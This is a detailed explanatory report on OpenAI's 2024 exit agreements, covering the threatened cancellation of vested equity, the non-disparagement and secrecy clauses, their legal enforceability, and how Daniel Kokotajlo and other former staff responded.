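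In a fuller statement to Vox on 22 May, OpenAI promised never to take away vested equity, even from people who had not signed, but did not mention tender offers. Piper called on the company to promise not to exclude anyone from a sale for refusing to sign a document or criticising OpenAI. Some former employees she spoke to were still nervous after the company's public reassurances, because the LLC agreement gave it so many other ways to retaliate.

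## Whether the terms could have been enforced

No court appears to have ruled on OpenAI's exit terms. OpenAI maintains that it never cancelled anyone's vested units. If that is right, no former employee had a cancellation to challenge in court. There is also no public record of the company taking action against a former employee for criticising it. A dispute over the release would have gone to private arbitration, where decisions rarely become public and do not bind later cases. Lawyers can therefore only predict whether the terms would have been enforced, and the prediction varies by clause.

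Enforceability also depends on which state's law applies. Aestas, LLC was a Delaware company, so Delaware law bears on whether OpenAI could cancel units under the LLC agreement. California law governs the general release (paragraph 23), including its promises of silence.

Delaware law was more favorable to OpenAI. The state's limited liability company statute sets out a policy of giving as much effect as possible to whatever the members agree. In January 2024 the Delaware Supreme Court, in *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie*, allowed a partnership to withhold money from former partners who later competed with it, because they had agreed to that condition. OpenAI could have relied on the case to defend section 7.5(c). But the Cantor partnership agreement stated exactly what would make partners lose the money, whereas OpenAI's staff had agreed to sign a release they had not yet seen.

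### What counts as a general release

The day after Piper's first article, the pseudonymous lawyer Vilfredo's Ghost (2024) argued in *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees* that the promise of silence was unenforceable. The lawyer was not licensed in California or Delaware and had not seen the contracts, so the argument rests on general principles of contract law.

A valid contract needs a "meeting of the minds", meaning that both sides accept the same terms. OpenAI's staff had agreed to sign a general release, which lawyers do not expect to include a lifelong ban on criticism. On this view, OpenAI could not demand the ban as part of a general release.

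The published contract gives this argument considerable support. Section 7.5(c) calls for a release "of claims against the Company and the other Members", and "the Company" is Aestas, which held the equity and did not employ the researchers. The document OpenAI presented was an agreement with a different company, OpenAI OpCo, and it waived claims about discrimination, bonuses and much else that had little to do with Aestas. So OpenAI may have asked for more than it was entitled to, even without the non-disparagement clause.

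OpenAI would have answered that section 7.5(c) required the release to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company". If the company could decide on the substance, it could arguably add a promise of silence. Section 7.1(b), by comparison, requires someone transferring units to provide paperwork "in form and substance reasonably satisfactory to the Company". The absence of "reasonably" from 7.5(c) suggests that the drafters meant to give the company more discretion there.

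But 7.5(c) also lacks the "sole and absolute discretion" that other parts of section 7 give the company, so the company's power to reject a release seems to lie somewhere between the two. Delaware law reads a duty of good faith into every contract, and an LLC agreement cannot remove it. A former employee could have argued that "acceptable" let OpenAI insist on a properly drafted waiver of claims but not on whatever else it wanted.

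The three limits that follow, on indemnification, unpaid profits and events after the departure, help either side less than they appear to. A lawyer might stretch the last one to cover the right to criticise what OpenAI did later, though it more naturally refers to legal claims. OpenAI could have replied that the list of things a release must not do does not include requiring silence. Still, every item on the list is something a waiver of claims might affect, which suggests that the drafters had an ordinary waiver in mind.

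Vilfredo's Ghost allowed that this argument could fail if the contract defined "general release" more broadly than lawyers usually do. People who sign a contract are bound by its definitions whether or not they read them. The separation letter bases the duty to sign on section 4 of the employee's "Unit Grant Agreements", the contracts that awarded the units. Vox did not publish those agreements. If section 4 mentions non-disparagement, OpenAI's position was much stronger. The letter itself refers only to "a release of claims agreement".

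### Whether OpenAI gave anything in return

Even a clearly worded promise usually needs consideration, meaning something of value given in return. Most American employees work "at will", which means the employer can end the job at any time. The employer can therefore ask for a new promise in return for keeping them on, and anyone who dislikes the promise can quit. Vilfredo's Ghost pointed out that this does not work with vested units, because the employee already has a right to them and so gets no new benefit from being allowed to keep them.

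OpenAI could have replied that keeping the units had always been conditional on delivering a release. Someone who had not delivered one did not yet have a secure right to the units, so letting them keep the units was worth something. That is a good reply if the release is an ordinary waiver of claims, since the LLC agreement had called for one from the start.

Leaving the units alone could count as consideration for the non-disparagement clause only if OpenAI was entitled to reject a release without one. If it was, OpenAI made a real concession, and courts do not normally ask whether both sides of a bargain are worth the same. Otherwise, it was asking people to make a further promise to keep something they had already earned. The argument about consideration therefore also depends on the meaning of "acceptable".

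OpenAI could have fixed this easily. Vilfredo's Ghost suggested adding a small benefit for the employee, such as a promise by the company not to disparage them, and thought this would make the clause enforceable. The published release has no such promise. OpenAI left mutual non-disparagement agreements in place in May 2024, so some former employees seem to have had them. Those agreements would have been harder to challenge.

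People who had signed were in a weaker position than people who had not. They could still argue that OpenAI gave them nothing in return, or that it got their signature through economic duress, by threatening to take property it had no right to take. But several terms in the release would have weakened their case. In paragraph 9 the employee confirms that there was no duress, which would have made duress harder to argue without ruling it out. In paragraph 16 the employee confirms having relied on nothing that OpenAI's representatives told them, so a misleading email would have been harder to use against the company, although California courts don't generally let a company use such a term to escape liability for fraud. Paragraph 22 sets aside the usual rule that an unclear contract is read against the side that wrote it.

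Under paragraph 18, if a court finds one term invalid, the others remain in force. A former employee who successfully challenged the non-disparagement term could therefore have recovered the right to criticise OpenAI and still have had no right to sue it over an unpaid bonus.

### Sending in a plain release

Soon after the terms became public, some readers suggested that a departing employee could get around them by having a lawyer write an ordinary waiver of claims that matched section 7.5(c), signing it, and delivering it within the 60 days. On this view, it was a mistake either to sign OpenAI's document or to refuse and send nothing.

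The second half of that advice is clearly right. Someone who delivered nothing had failed to meet the condition on any reading of the contract, but with a plain waiver they could at least argue that they had met it and that OpenAI had no good reason to reject the document.

The plan would have been risky, and better suited to creating a good record for a later dispute than to avoiding one. OpenAI could have rejected the release and treated the units as cancelled, leaving the employee to go to court or arbitration to get them back. The employee would also have given up claims against the company without knowing whether this had saved the equity. A plain release would not have protected access to tender offers either, because the company's power to choose who could sell did not depend on 7.5(c).

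### California's rules on exit agreements

Section 12964.5 of California's Government Code, in the version that took effect in January 2022, forbids employers to include any term in a separation agreement that stops a person disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. A non-disparagement clause that restricts what someone can disclose about working conditions must say, in substance, that they remain free to discuss conduct they have reason to believe is unlawful. A term that breaks these rules is unenforceable.

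The 2024 release does not contain that sentence. It allows people to disclose sexual harassment and preserves rights that nobody can waive, so OpenAI could have argued that it had said much the same thing. That argument would have been weak, because the legislature prescribed the wording so that employees would not have to work out which rights they still had. A former employee who wanted to describe what she reasonably believed was fraud or discrimination would have had a strong case.

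The statute was less useful to someone who thought OpenAI was being reckless, because few laws in 2024 governed how carefully a company had to test an AI model. A researcher could believe the testing was dangerously rushed without believing it was illegal. The missing sentence might have made the whole non-disparagement clause unenforceable, whatever the criticism was about. But a judge could also have struck out the clause only as far as it covered unlawful acts.

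The same statute requires the employer to tell people that they may consult a lawyer and to give them a reasonable time to do so, which must be at least five business days. Seven days include five business days unless there is a public holiday, so OpenAI may have based its deadline on this minimum. But meeting the minimum does not automatically make a deadline reasonable, and OpenAI's refusals to give people longer would have counted against it.

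California also voids most promises not to compete with a former employer, and some courts have extended this to promises not to recruit former colleagues. That made it doubtful that OpenAI could enforce the part of paragraph 14 that banned interfering with its relationships with its staff.

### The waiting period for employees over 40

Federal law has a stricter timetable for older employees. Under the Older Workers Benefit Protection Act, a person aged 40 or over can waive a claim of age discrimination only if the employer gives them at least 21 days to consider the agreement and seven days after signing to change their mind. The 21-day minimum rises to 45 days for a group redundancy programme. Employers can't shorten the seven-day period.

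Paragraph 6 of OpenAI's release waives age claims by name, but paragraph 24 gives the employee only seven days to sign, and nothing in the document allows time to withdraw. The statute also requires the employer to pay something beyond what the person is already entitled to. OpenAI paid only in vested units, so the consideration problem also arises here, under an express rule. The waiver of age claims was almost certainly invalid for anyone over 40.

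OpenAI may have had another version for employees aged 40 or over. In the published release, paragraphs 4 and 8 are "intentionally left blank", and paragraph 2 makes the units depend on the agreement's "non-revocation", although no other paragraph mentions revoking it. Somebody may have removed the terms on age claims from a longer form because the employee was under 40. That would explain the gaps, but not why the age waiver stayed in.

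In any case, this law would have helped few people speak. It protects the right to sue over age discrimination, and an invalid age waiver does not affect the promise not to disparage OpenAI.

### Labour law

The National Labor Relations Act covers most private-sector employees, unionized or not, but not managers and supervisors. An OpenAI engineer could therefore have had rights under the act that the head of a research team did not.

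The leading decision on exit agreements came from a dispute at a Michigan hospital. In June 2020, the hospital told furloughed union members that they had permanently lost their jobs and offered them severance agreements without involving the union, according to the Sixth Circuit's *NLRB v. McLaren Macomb* (2024). In 2023, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) held that an employer breaks the law by offering an agreement whose non-disparagement or confidentiality terms require employees to give up their rights under federal labor law, even if no one signs it and the employer never enforces it.

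That was the Board's position when OpenAI sent out its documents in spring 2024. Paragraph 10 of the release, which required the terms to be kept secret, looks particularly vulnerable, because former colleagues who compare their exit terms are discussing pay. OpenAI had a better defence than the hospital, since paragraphs 10 and 14 both exempt "protected concerted activity". But the Board has often found that a general exception does not make an overly broad ban lawful.

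The decision has lost support since then but still stood in autumn 2026. In September 2024 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the hospital without adopting the Board's new standard. Fredrikson, a law firm, took this to mean that the standard remained in force as Board precedent. In February 2025 the Board's acting general counsel, its chief prosecutor, withdrew the guidance that set out a broad reading of the decision. But such guidance is not binding, and an administrative judge relied on the decision as recently as May 2026, according to Venable's *Will the NLRB Revisit McLaren Macomb?* (2026).

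In April 2026 the Board itself applied *McLaren Macomb* against Prime Communications. Two of the three members said they were following it as existing precedent and would be open to reconsidering it (NLRB, 2026). A third Republican member joined the Board in August, and by custom it takes three votes to overturn a precedent (Brightmine, 2026). The general counsel has since asked the Board to overturn *McLaren Macomb* in a case about a radiology practice (Foley, *A New NLRB Roadmap for Reversing McLaren Macomb*, 2026).

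The new majority is willing to reverse earlier rulings. In September it overturned one about employees who commit misconduct during protected activity, according to Littler's *NLRB Returns to Mixed-Motive Standard for Punishment of Employee Misconduct* (2026). No reversal of the hospital decision had emerged by late October.

This is mostly of historical interest for people who left OpenAI in 2024. They generally had six months to file a charge with the Board, and that period had ended before the decision came under serious threat.

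### Whistleblowers and the SEC

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, pays people who report violations 10% to 30% of the money collected in cases where the penalties exceed $1 million. Its Rule 21F-17 forbids any action to impede someone from contacting the agency about a possible violation, including threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

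A company can break this rule through its paperwork alone. In 2015 the SEC penalised KBR, an engineering company, over the wording of a confidentiality statement, although the agency knew of no employee the statement had stopped from reporting. It has applied the same approach to agreements that waive awards for reporting, reasoning that people are less likely to report if they have signed away the reward. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements let people go to the authorities but made them give up any award for doing so.

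OpenAI's release had a similar structure. Paragraph 5 let people go to agencies but waived any money that might result. OpenAI could have argued that this waiver did not cover SEC awards because the SEC acts for the public, not for an employee. It could also have relied on the narrower waiver in paragraph 20. Both are reasonable readings of the text, but the rule is meant to keep people from being discouraged from going to the SEC, and a waiver that needs such careful reading could easily discourage them.

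The exception for agencies had another gap. It applied to the release, but the confidentiality agreement that employees signed when they joined remained "in full force and effect". If the older agreement prevented someone from taking confidential information to the SEC, the release may not have changed that.

In June 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC, and a follow-up letter dated 1 July became public two weeks later. *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (Bloomberg Law, 2024) reports their allegations that OpenAI's agreements barred staff from reporting securities violations to the agency and made them waive whistleblower awards. Republican senator Chuck Grassley then wrote to Altman asking for the revised agreements and details of any SEC investigations (Grassley, 2024). The whistleblowers' lawyer said the SEC had responded, but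 no finding or penalty against OpenAI over the agreements appears to have become public.

The allegation about awards fits the published release fairly well, but paragraph 5 of the release expressly allowed staff to contact the SEC, contrary to what the complaint alleged. The complaint also covered OpenAI's employment agreements, which may have been worse.

### How unusual lawyers thought the practice was

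Not every lawyer found the terms shocking. The lawyer who drafts such agreements, and who thought a seven-day deadline indefensible, initially set out to defend OpenAI. This lawyer thought that people who receive equity should expect to sign a non-disparagement clause, and that it would be surprising if its competitor Anthropic did not use such clauses too. The lawyer also thought that employees who agree to sign a future release without consulting a lawyer have themselves to blame for what it contains, and that a company like OpenAI would never withdraw a job offer because a candidate had a lawyer review the contract.

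This argument has some merit. The people OpenAI was hiring were in high demand at other companies and had more power to negotiate than almost any other employees. Vilfredo's Ghost made a similar point, doubting that they could escape the contract by arguing that they had no realistic chance to negotiate it.

But even the lawyer who drafts these agreements did not think it fair to turn a "release of claims" into a permanent ban on criticism and forbid the employee to mention the ban. Benton-Hayes, the employment lawyer who gave Vox a much harsher view, objected specifically to the threat against vested equity. Both lawyers can be right, because it may be quite normal for a company to ask for silence when it grants equity or in exchange for severance, but very unusual to threaten to take back equity that has already vested.

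### Why a doubtful clause can still keep people quiet

Together, these arguments make it unlikely that OpenAI could have enforced the promise of silence in full. Its power to cancel units was less clearly invalid, especially against someone who had not sent in a release. But departing employees had to decide what to do before anyone had tested either point.

A lawyer's opinion was fairly cheap to get, but acting on it was harder. One commenter on Vilfredo's Ghost's post guessed that an opinion would cost in the low thousands of dollars, and that anyone about to risk a large liability would want a more thorough study.

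The engineer in the earlier example signed to keep units worth $1 million and stood to lose $1.5 million if OpenAI proved a breach. If her lawyer puts the chance that the non-disparagement clause is invalid at 80%, and she sees a 25% chance that OpenAI would pursue her for a critical article, her chance of losing the $1.5 million is 5%. The article would earn her little or nothing, and its expected cost would be $75,000, not counting the time and worry of an arbitration she would probably win.

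The secrecy clause also made the terms harder to contest. Signers could consult a lawyer but could not openly compare advice or share the cost of a challenge. They also would not have heard that OpenAI had changed its threat after one man challenged it.

People who signed could also have reasons other than money to comply. One former employee who signed, and who later worked at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that, according to more recent legal advice, the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. They did not recall the financial penalties ever affecting their decisions, and thought suing someone over reasonable safety criticism would be against OpenAI's own interests. But they thought having signed had probably influenced them somewhat, because they wanted AI companies to see them as someone who kept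 agreements and could be trusted with confidential information.

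## The people who refused, signed or kept silent

Daniel Kokotajlo refused OpenAI's exit terms in April 2024. He expected to lose his vested units and did not know whether a court would enforce the terms. He has since described the decision in forum comments, a public statement and several interviews. Most of his former colleagues have said much less, so what outsiders know about signing comes from a small and rather unrepresentative group.

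### Why Kokotajlo left OpenAI

Kokotajlo had been a doctoral student in philosophy at the University of North Carolina, according to the encyclopedia article *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*. In 2021 he published a forecast of AI progress up to 2026, and in 2022 he joined OpenAI as a governance researcher, a policy job.

In a statement posted on 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo said he had joined in the hope that OpenAI would invest much more in safety research as its systems became more capable, but that in his view it never did. He told The New York Times that he had urged Altman in 2023 to "pivot to safety", and that Altman had claimed to agree but little had changed. This is his account of a private conversation, but he gave much the same reason when he quit, writing online that he had lost confidence that OpenAI "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI".

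Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that of about 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence at OpenAI, only about 16 remained by that August. He described the departures as a slow and steady exodus.

### How he and his wife decided

Kokotajlo understood from the exit documents, and from what OpenAI told him, that refusing to sign would cost him his vested equity.

Kokotajlo gave his fullest account of what followed about a year later, in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He and his wife discussed for some time whether to sign, consulted friends and got some legal advice. They could easily have decided to sign. One argument he found powerful was that he could sign, keep the money and criticise OpenAI anyway, because the company would never dare to sue him or take his equity. He suspected that many others had accepted this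 argument.

He was also more frightened than he later thought he needed to be. He did not know the law and thought the terms might be standard practice. He worried about being sued and about breaking the law by accident. He expected only a small news story and some approval from people who worry about AI safety.

The money mattered less to him than it might have to someone else, because after two years at OpenAI his family was comfortable without the units. He also thought superintelligent AI would probably transform the world by the end of the decade, and he asked himself what he would rather have afterward.

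Kokotajlo wrote in a forum comment that he wanted to remain able to criticise OpenAI but was not yet sure what he would want to say. He told the company that he could not sign because he did not think the policy was ethical. By his account, the company accepted this and they parted ways.

Although he refused to sign the exit agreement, he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement from when he joined, as he pointed out.

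### How much he stood to lose

Kokotajlo wrote that the equity was hard to value but "probably would have been about 85%" of his family's net worth, at least. When another forum user asked him to clarify, he agreed that it was like having $15 left after giving up $85. The 85% was therefore a share of a total that included the equity.

TIME put the equity at about $2 million. If both figures are right, the family had about $2.35 million, including roughly $350,000 outside OpenAI units. That is plausible for someone who had earned around $300,000 a year before tax for two years.

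The $2 million also fits OpenAI's usual pay. With a typical grant of $500,000 a year, about $1 million in units would have vested over two years, valued at their price when granted. OpenAI's valuation then roughly tripled between two employee sales, so the same units could have been worth as much as $3 million, depending on when he received them.

Other reports are vaguer. Piper wrote of "a huge sum of money", and the careers charity 80,000 Hours referred to millions of dollars. When Patel suggested "at least $2 million" in their interview, Kokotajlo did not dispute the figure. All of these are estimates of what the units might fetch in a sale that OpenAI controlled.

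### What became of his units

Piper's first article reported that Kokotajlo had confirmed he "had to surrender" the money. He believed this at the time, but the contract's 60-day deadline had not yet passed. He resigned in April, so it could not have passed before 31 May. OpenAI wrote to former employees on 23 May that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed.

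OpenAI appears never to have cancelled Daniel Kokotajlo's units. *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)* states that he confirmed in May 2024 that he had kept them, and 80,000 Hours later described him as having risked the money, not lost it. He does not seem to have said publicly whether he has since sold the units.

The dates also affect how much weight to give OpenAI's assurance that it has never cancelled anyone's vested equity. In the best-known case of refusal, the company dropped the threat after days of bad publicity and at least a week before it could have carried it out. That case therefore doesn't show what OpenAI would have done to someone unknown to the public who refused.

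### From forum comments to Vox

The story began when a forum user, who had heard that Kokotajlo had left without signing, suggested that people who fund AI safety work should reward him, partly to encourage others to refuse to sign. Kokotajlo replied with the comments about his net worth and remaining obligations. He added that his family was fine and that he was a bit scared of media attention.

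Readers were at first unsure what he had given up. One assumed he meant unvested equity, because companies do not usually make people sign away the right to criticise them in order to keep vested equity. Another guessed correctly that the vested units were at stake, but was not at all confident.

Kokotajlo could discuss this because he had not signed. People who had signed could not easily have explained why his sacrifice was real.

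The resignations of Sutskever and Leike on 14 May made many people wonder why former OpenAI staff said so little. Three days later Piper reported that she had seen the exit agreement, and she named Kokotajlo as someone who had refused to sign it. She thanked former employees who had shared evidence under pressure and at significant personal cost. She did not identify them, so it is unclear whether Kokotajlo gave her any documents. Some of her sources may well have been breaking the secrecy clause.

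Piper updated the article several times, but the lifelong ban on criticism and the threat to vested equity were both in it from the start. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) copied the central passage to his blog on the day the article appeared, and his copy matches the later version.

Kokotajlo had not expected the uproar, or that current employees would press the company to change its policy. He told Patel it was "kind of like a spiritual experience".

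### Did everyone before him sign?

A person close to OpenAI told Piper they knew of nobody before Kokotajlo who had not signed. Many people then stated as fact that everyone who left before him had signed, but the public statements of former staff support only a narrower claim.

| Former employee | Position on the exit agreement | Vested units at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, governance researcher | Refused | Yes |
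| Leopold Aschenbrenner, safety researcher | Refused, shortly before Kokotajlo | No |
| Cullen O'Keefe, who worked on policy and law | Not subject to it, for reasons he did not give | Not known |
| Gretchen Krueger, policy researcher | Not subject to it, for reasons not made public | Not known |
| Geoffrey Irving, later at the UK AI Safety Institute | Never under one | No |
| Beth Barnes, later at METR | Signed | Yes |
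| Jacob Hilton, researcher | Signed | Had a financial interest in OpenAI |
| William Saunders, safety researcher | Gave "no comment" on why he quit | Not known |

Aschenbrenner is the clearest exception to the broad claim. OpenAI fired him earlier in 2024, reportedly for leaking. He has said the company told him he was fired for raising security concerns with the board, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. He denies that a document he shared was sensitive.

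Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI for less than a year, so none of his equity had vested. According to Kokotajlo, OpenAI offered to let Aschenbrenner have some if he signed the exit agreement, and he refused. Aschenbrenner has put the amount at close to $1 million, and Kokotajlo believes Aschenbrenner really did lose it.

This offer was very different legally, because OpenAI was proposing to give Aschenbrenner something he had not yet earned. Kokotajlo thought this was why the company felt no need to reverse its decision about Aschenbrenner. The two refusals look similar personally, since each man turned down a great deal of money and expected the loss to be permanent.

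O'Keefe might also be an exception to the narrower claim. He left in the months before the story broke, when OpenAI was sending out the restrictive documents, and announced soon afterwards that he was under no non-disparagement obligation. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* grouped him with Krueger and a third former employee, Evan Hubinger, as people who either had not signed or had never been asked to. If O'Keefe had vested units and turned the agreement down, he may have done the same as Kokotajlo and not mentioned it.

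In her second article, Piper was more cautious than her source had been. She wrote, in the passage that Pixel Envy quoted, that "most" former employees gave in. The unnamed man who hired a lawyer did not at first. In a statement carried by Quartz, OpenAI also referred to times "when people didn't sign the departure documents". Other people may therefore have refused, or the company may have meant only the recent refusals.

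Nobody is publicly known to have refused to sign with vested units at stake before Kokotajlo did. That is remarkable for a company with hundreds of former employees, but anyone who refused quietly would not appear in the record. They would have had good reason to stay quiet, because they needed OpenAI's permission to sell their units.

### What people knew when they signed

Kokotajlo told Patel that several of his friends had signed on their last day without reading all the paperwork. The paperwork began with a warning that they would lose their equity if they did not sign. The promise not to criticise the company came a couple of pages later, and he thought some people never noticed it.

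Barnes knew about the clause but did not take it literally. Her comment appeared under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, and it was treated as hers in the prediction market *Which of the names below will I receive significant evidence are NOT*, where people bet play money on who was free to speak. She remembered thinking that the clause could not mean OpenAI would sue her over a true or reasonable statement, because that would be absurd. She was fairly sure it had never occurred to her that the company could take back her equity or stop her selling it. She sold all of it in 2023 to avoid a conflict of interest with her work at METR.

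These accounts suggest that not everyone who signed did so because of the threat. People who didn't read the agreement, or who found the clause too silly to worry about, weren't weighing their right to speak against their vested equity. Those who asked for more time and received warnings about their equity plainly were, and Vox's evidence comes mostly from them. There is no way to tell which experience was more common.

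It is also unclear how many people knew about the terms before they decided to resign. Piper wrote that vague rumours circulated inside OpenAI but that many employees did not know the details. Kokotajlo described learning what he had to sign as he left, and his friends evidently had not heard enough to make them read carefully. Saunders and O'Keefe made only brief statements, from which it is unclear what they knew beforehand. O'Keefe's legal work might have made him more likely than most to understand the contract he signed when he joined, but that contract mentioned only a general release.

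### What silence could mean

Saunders resigned from the superalignment team in February 2024. He posted a description of his work there, and when someone asked why he had left, he answered "no comment". He may have signed an agreement, as readers assumed, but he could equally have been protecting colleagues or deciding what he thought. That June he signed an open letter asking AI companies to let their staff warn the public about risks.

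Leike's two-word announcement that he had resigned also led observers to opposite conclusions. Some argued that he must be very worried, because a man with nothing bad to report would have added a few kind words. Others argued that there could be no emergency, because a man who was really worried would have broken any agreement to warn people. The announcement was too short to support either conclusion. When Leike did explain himself, he complained in part that his team had been short of computing power.

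A made-up example shows how the secrecy affected this kind of reasoning. Suppose 100 people leave a company, 30 of them have serious criticisms, and half of the critics normally speak up. The public hears from 15 critics and can reasonably guess that there are about 15 more. If all 100 have secretly promised not to criticise the company and keep the promise, the public hears from none of them. An outsider who doesn't know about the promise will conclude that there are hardly any critics, when there are still 30.

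After the promise became public, outsiders could no longer treat silence as approval, but it would have been just as wrong to assume that every silent person was a gagged critic. Barnes thought other pressures mattered more than the promise, including ordinary confidentiality and the informal power of AI companies, which can stop collaborating with a critic or make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there. Many researchers would also rather be neutral experts than campaigners.

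*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed. The estimate began with a list of former staff, so it was bound to include people who had never agreed to anything. At least three, including Irving, wrote in to say so and came off the list. People who were still under the agreement could not write in to confirm it, so the list could be corrected only by removing names.

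The list's compilers worried most about the people on it who worked in government. They named Paul Christiano, then head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and Jade Leung, chief technology officer at its British counterpart, but did not know whether either had signed. They argued that nobody could be trusted to evaluate or regulate AI while legally bound not to criticise a leading AI company.

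Hilton disagreed, although he thought OpenAI's use of the agreements was highly inappropriate. He said that people in such jobs already avoid attacking companies in public because they do not want to seem partisan, and that several of the jobs required them to give up their equity anyway. He doubted that the agreement had constrained them much in their official duties. Another commenter replied that an official may occasionally have to speak out against a company, and that a secret reason not to would then matter a great deal.

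Hilton is probably right about the routine work, since an official who finds a fault in a model can report it without insulting anyone. But the objection to the secrecy holds even if no official ever softened a judgment, because the public could not check.

Hilton spoke openly about his agreement after OpenAI released him from it. Krueger was not subject to the exit agreement, so she did not need a release to speak. Gizmodo reported that on 22 May, the day before OpenAI wrote to former staff, she posted that she had quit, that she shared Leike's concerns and that she had others of her own.

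### Was it worth the money?

Before the terms became a scandal, forum users debated whether Kokotajlo had made a mistake. One asked whether, if he would have given the money away, his freedom to speak could do more good than a couple of million dollars in donations.

Some OpenAI staff intended to give their equity away. Barnes had made a legally binding pledge in 2021 to donate 80% of hers. If Kokotajlo had signed and donated the same share of a $2 million stake, charities would have received $1.6 million. This slightly overstates the case for signing, because OpenAI did not let Barnes donate the units themselves. Kokotajlo would have had to wait for a sale and hope that the company let him take part.

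Another user replied that signing would have had bigger drawbacks than it seemed. This user thought Kokotajlo had a good chance of working in AI policy or leading an organisation, and that no one who had secretly promised not to criticise a major AI company should hold such a post. Others defended ordinary confidentiality agreements, which people sign for a short contract or even an office visit, but agreed that secret non-disparagement agreements were much worse.

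A more sceptical commenter, writing after the terms came out, asked who would give up millions of dollars to be able to post criticism that few people would read. The commenter added that Kokotajlo had revealed little about AI safety that the world needed to know, and that most of the criticism OpenAI then faced was about the exit terms. That is largely true. His confidentiality agreement covered most of what he had learned at work, so refusing to sign left him free to express opinions but still unable to disclose much.

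Kokotajlo's refusal helped to expose an arrangement that had silenced many other people, and OpenAI then abandoned it. This benefit hardly entered the debate. He did not foresee it, so it doesn't show that he judged the odds correctly. When asked at the time, he wrote that he did not know whether the sacrifice was worth it.

Kokotajlo's refusal also made people trust him. The blogger Scott Alexander, who later helped him write a widely read forecast called *AI 2027*, told Patel that it is hard to trust people in AI because so many of them have money invested in the hype. Alexander saw Kokotajlo's attempt to give up millions as a very strong sign of honesty. OpenAI backed down, so Kokotajlo kept his equity.

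## What OpenAI's leaders said they knew

As OpenAI backed down, its leaders described the threat to vested equity as an oversight. Altman posted on 18 May 2024 that he had not known about it, but Vox then published the LLC agreement with his signature on it. Gizmodo wrote that the leaked documents suggested he had known, while Business Insider wrote only that Vox's story questioned his denial.

The more cautious wording was better. Altman's post can mean several things, and a signature on a long contract is weaker evidence that the signer knew its terms than it looks. The evidence against some of his colleagues is stronger.

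### What Altman claimed in his post

Altman wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity, and nobody has produced a case in which it did. He wrote this within a day of the first article, so he or someone he trusted already had a fair idea of how the company had treated people who left.

He also promised that OpenAI would not take vested equity from people who refused to sign a separation agreement or a non-disparagement agreement. "Vested equity is vested equity, full stop," he wrote. The contract did not match this promise, because section 7.5(c) was still in force that day.

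Altman admitted in a post that there had been a provision about "potential equity cancellation in our previous exit docs", and wrote that it should never have been there. The word "previous" made the documents sound older than they were, since OpenAI had used the old terms as recently as 29 April. The power to cancel units came from the LLC agreement, which governed everyone's equity, including that of people with no plans to leave. OpenAI therefore could not remove the threat just by rewriting its exit forms, though someone who read only the post would have thought it could.

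Altman then denied knowing, writing "i did not know this was happening and i should have." By "this" he could have meant the clause in the LLC agreement, the letters and emails in which OpenAI used it to pressure people, or the ban on criticism that came with the release. Piper took him to mean that he hadn't known OpenAI had provisions threatening equity. But "happening" usually describes a practice rather than a clause. A chief executive could know that departing employees had to sign a release to keep their units and still not know that his staff were giving them a week to promise never to criticize the company. On that reading, the signature does not contradict his denial.

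Vox asked OpenAI whether Altman's statements contradicted the documents he had signed, and got no response to that question. It also asked whether and how the clauses could have got into the LLC agreement without Altman's knowledge. Kwon replied that the company was sorry for the distress it had caused and was working to fix the problem as quickly as possible, but he did not explain how the clauses got there.

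A company that expects lawsuits has good reasons to say little, so OpenAI's silence is not an admission. Still, if Altman had signed a long contract without reading all of it, Kwon could have said so in one sentence.

### When the company noticed

In a leaked message to staff, Kwon dated the discovery to about a month earlier, some five years after OpenAI introduced the provision. "The fact that it went this long before the catch is on me," he wrote. Altman similarly wrote in his post that the team had been fixing the standard exit paperwork for the past month or so. But OpenAI has also dated the discovery to February and the first changes to April.

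February was about three months before Kwon's message, so the two accounts seem to conflict, but both can be true if they describe different events. A lawyer might have spotted the clause in February, perhaps while preparing that month's employee share sale, and more senior people might have accepted only in April that it had to be removed. In that case, what Kwon called the catch was a decision to act on something the company already knew.

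If OpenAI's team did discover the problem in April, it may have "caught" the provision because a departing employee objected to it. Kokotajlo refused to sign that month, and the unnamed man who hired a lawyer also challenged the arrangement, though Vox did not say when.

OpenAI told Vox on 22 May that it was sorry to be "only changing this language now", which suggests that the changes it began in April had made little progress.

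These statements can all be true only if information spread slowly inside OpenAI. Somebody noticed the clause in February, the people responsible for exit paperwork began revising it in April, and nobody made the problem clear to the chief executive until Vox published its article in May. The company kept sending out the old terms in the meantime. That could happen at a fast-growing company a few months after a boardroom crisis.

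The February date makes Altman's denial harder to believe than the April date does, because it adds two months in which somebody could have told him. Altman did not say in his post when he found out, nor did OpenAI in its statements to Vox.

### Whose names were on the documents

Altman signed the contract that created the power to cancel units, while other executives signed the documents that leavers received.

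| Document | Signed by | What the signer could have learned from it |
|---|---|---|
| LLC agreement, April 2023 | Altman | People who left without delivering a release would lose their units |
| Separation letter | Kwon and Diane Yoon, vice president of people | Leavers had to sign a release within 60 days to keep vested units |
| General release | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer | Leavers promised silence and in return kept only what they had already earned |

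Kwon's position is the most awkward. He is a lawyer who had been OpenAI's general counsel, and the letter bearing his name told employees with vested units that they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them. The letter is short and the wording is plain, so anyone who read it would have understood the threat.

Companies often add an executive's signature to form letters automatically, so Kwon may not have looked at each one. But somebody at his level would normally have approved the form. In the parts of his message that Vox published, he took the blame for how long the provision had lasted and did not claim that he had never seen the letter.

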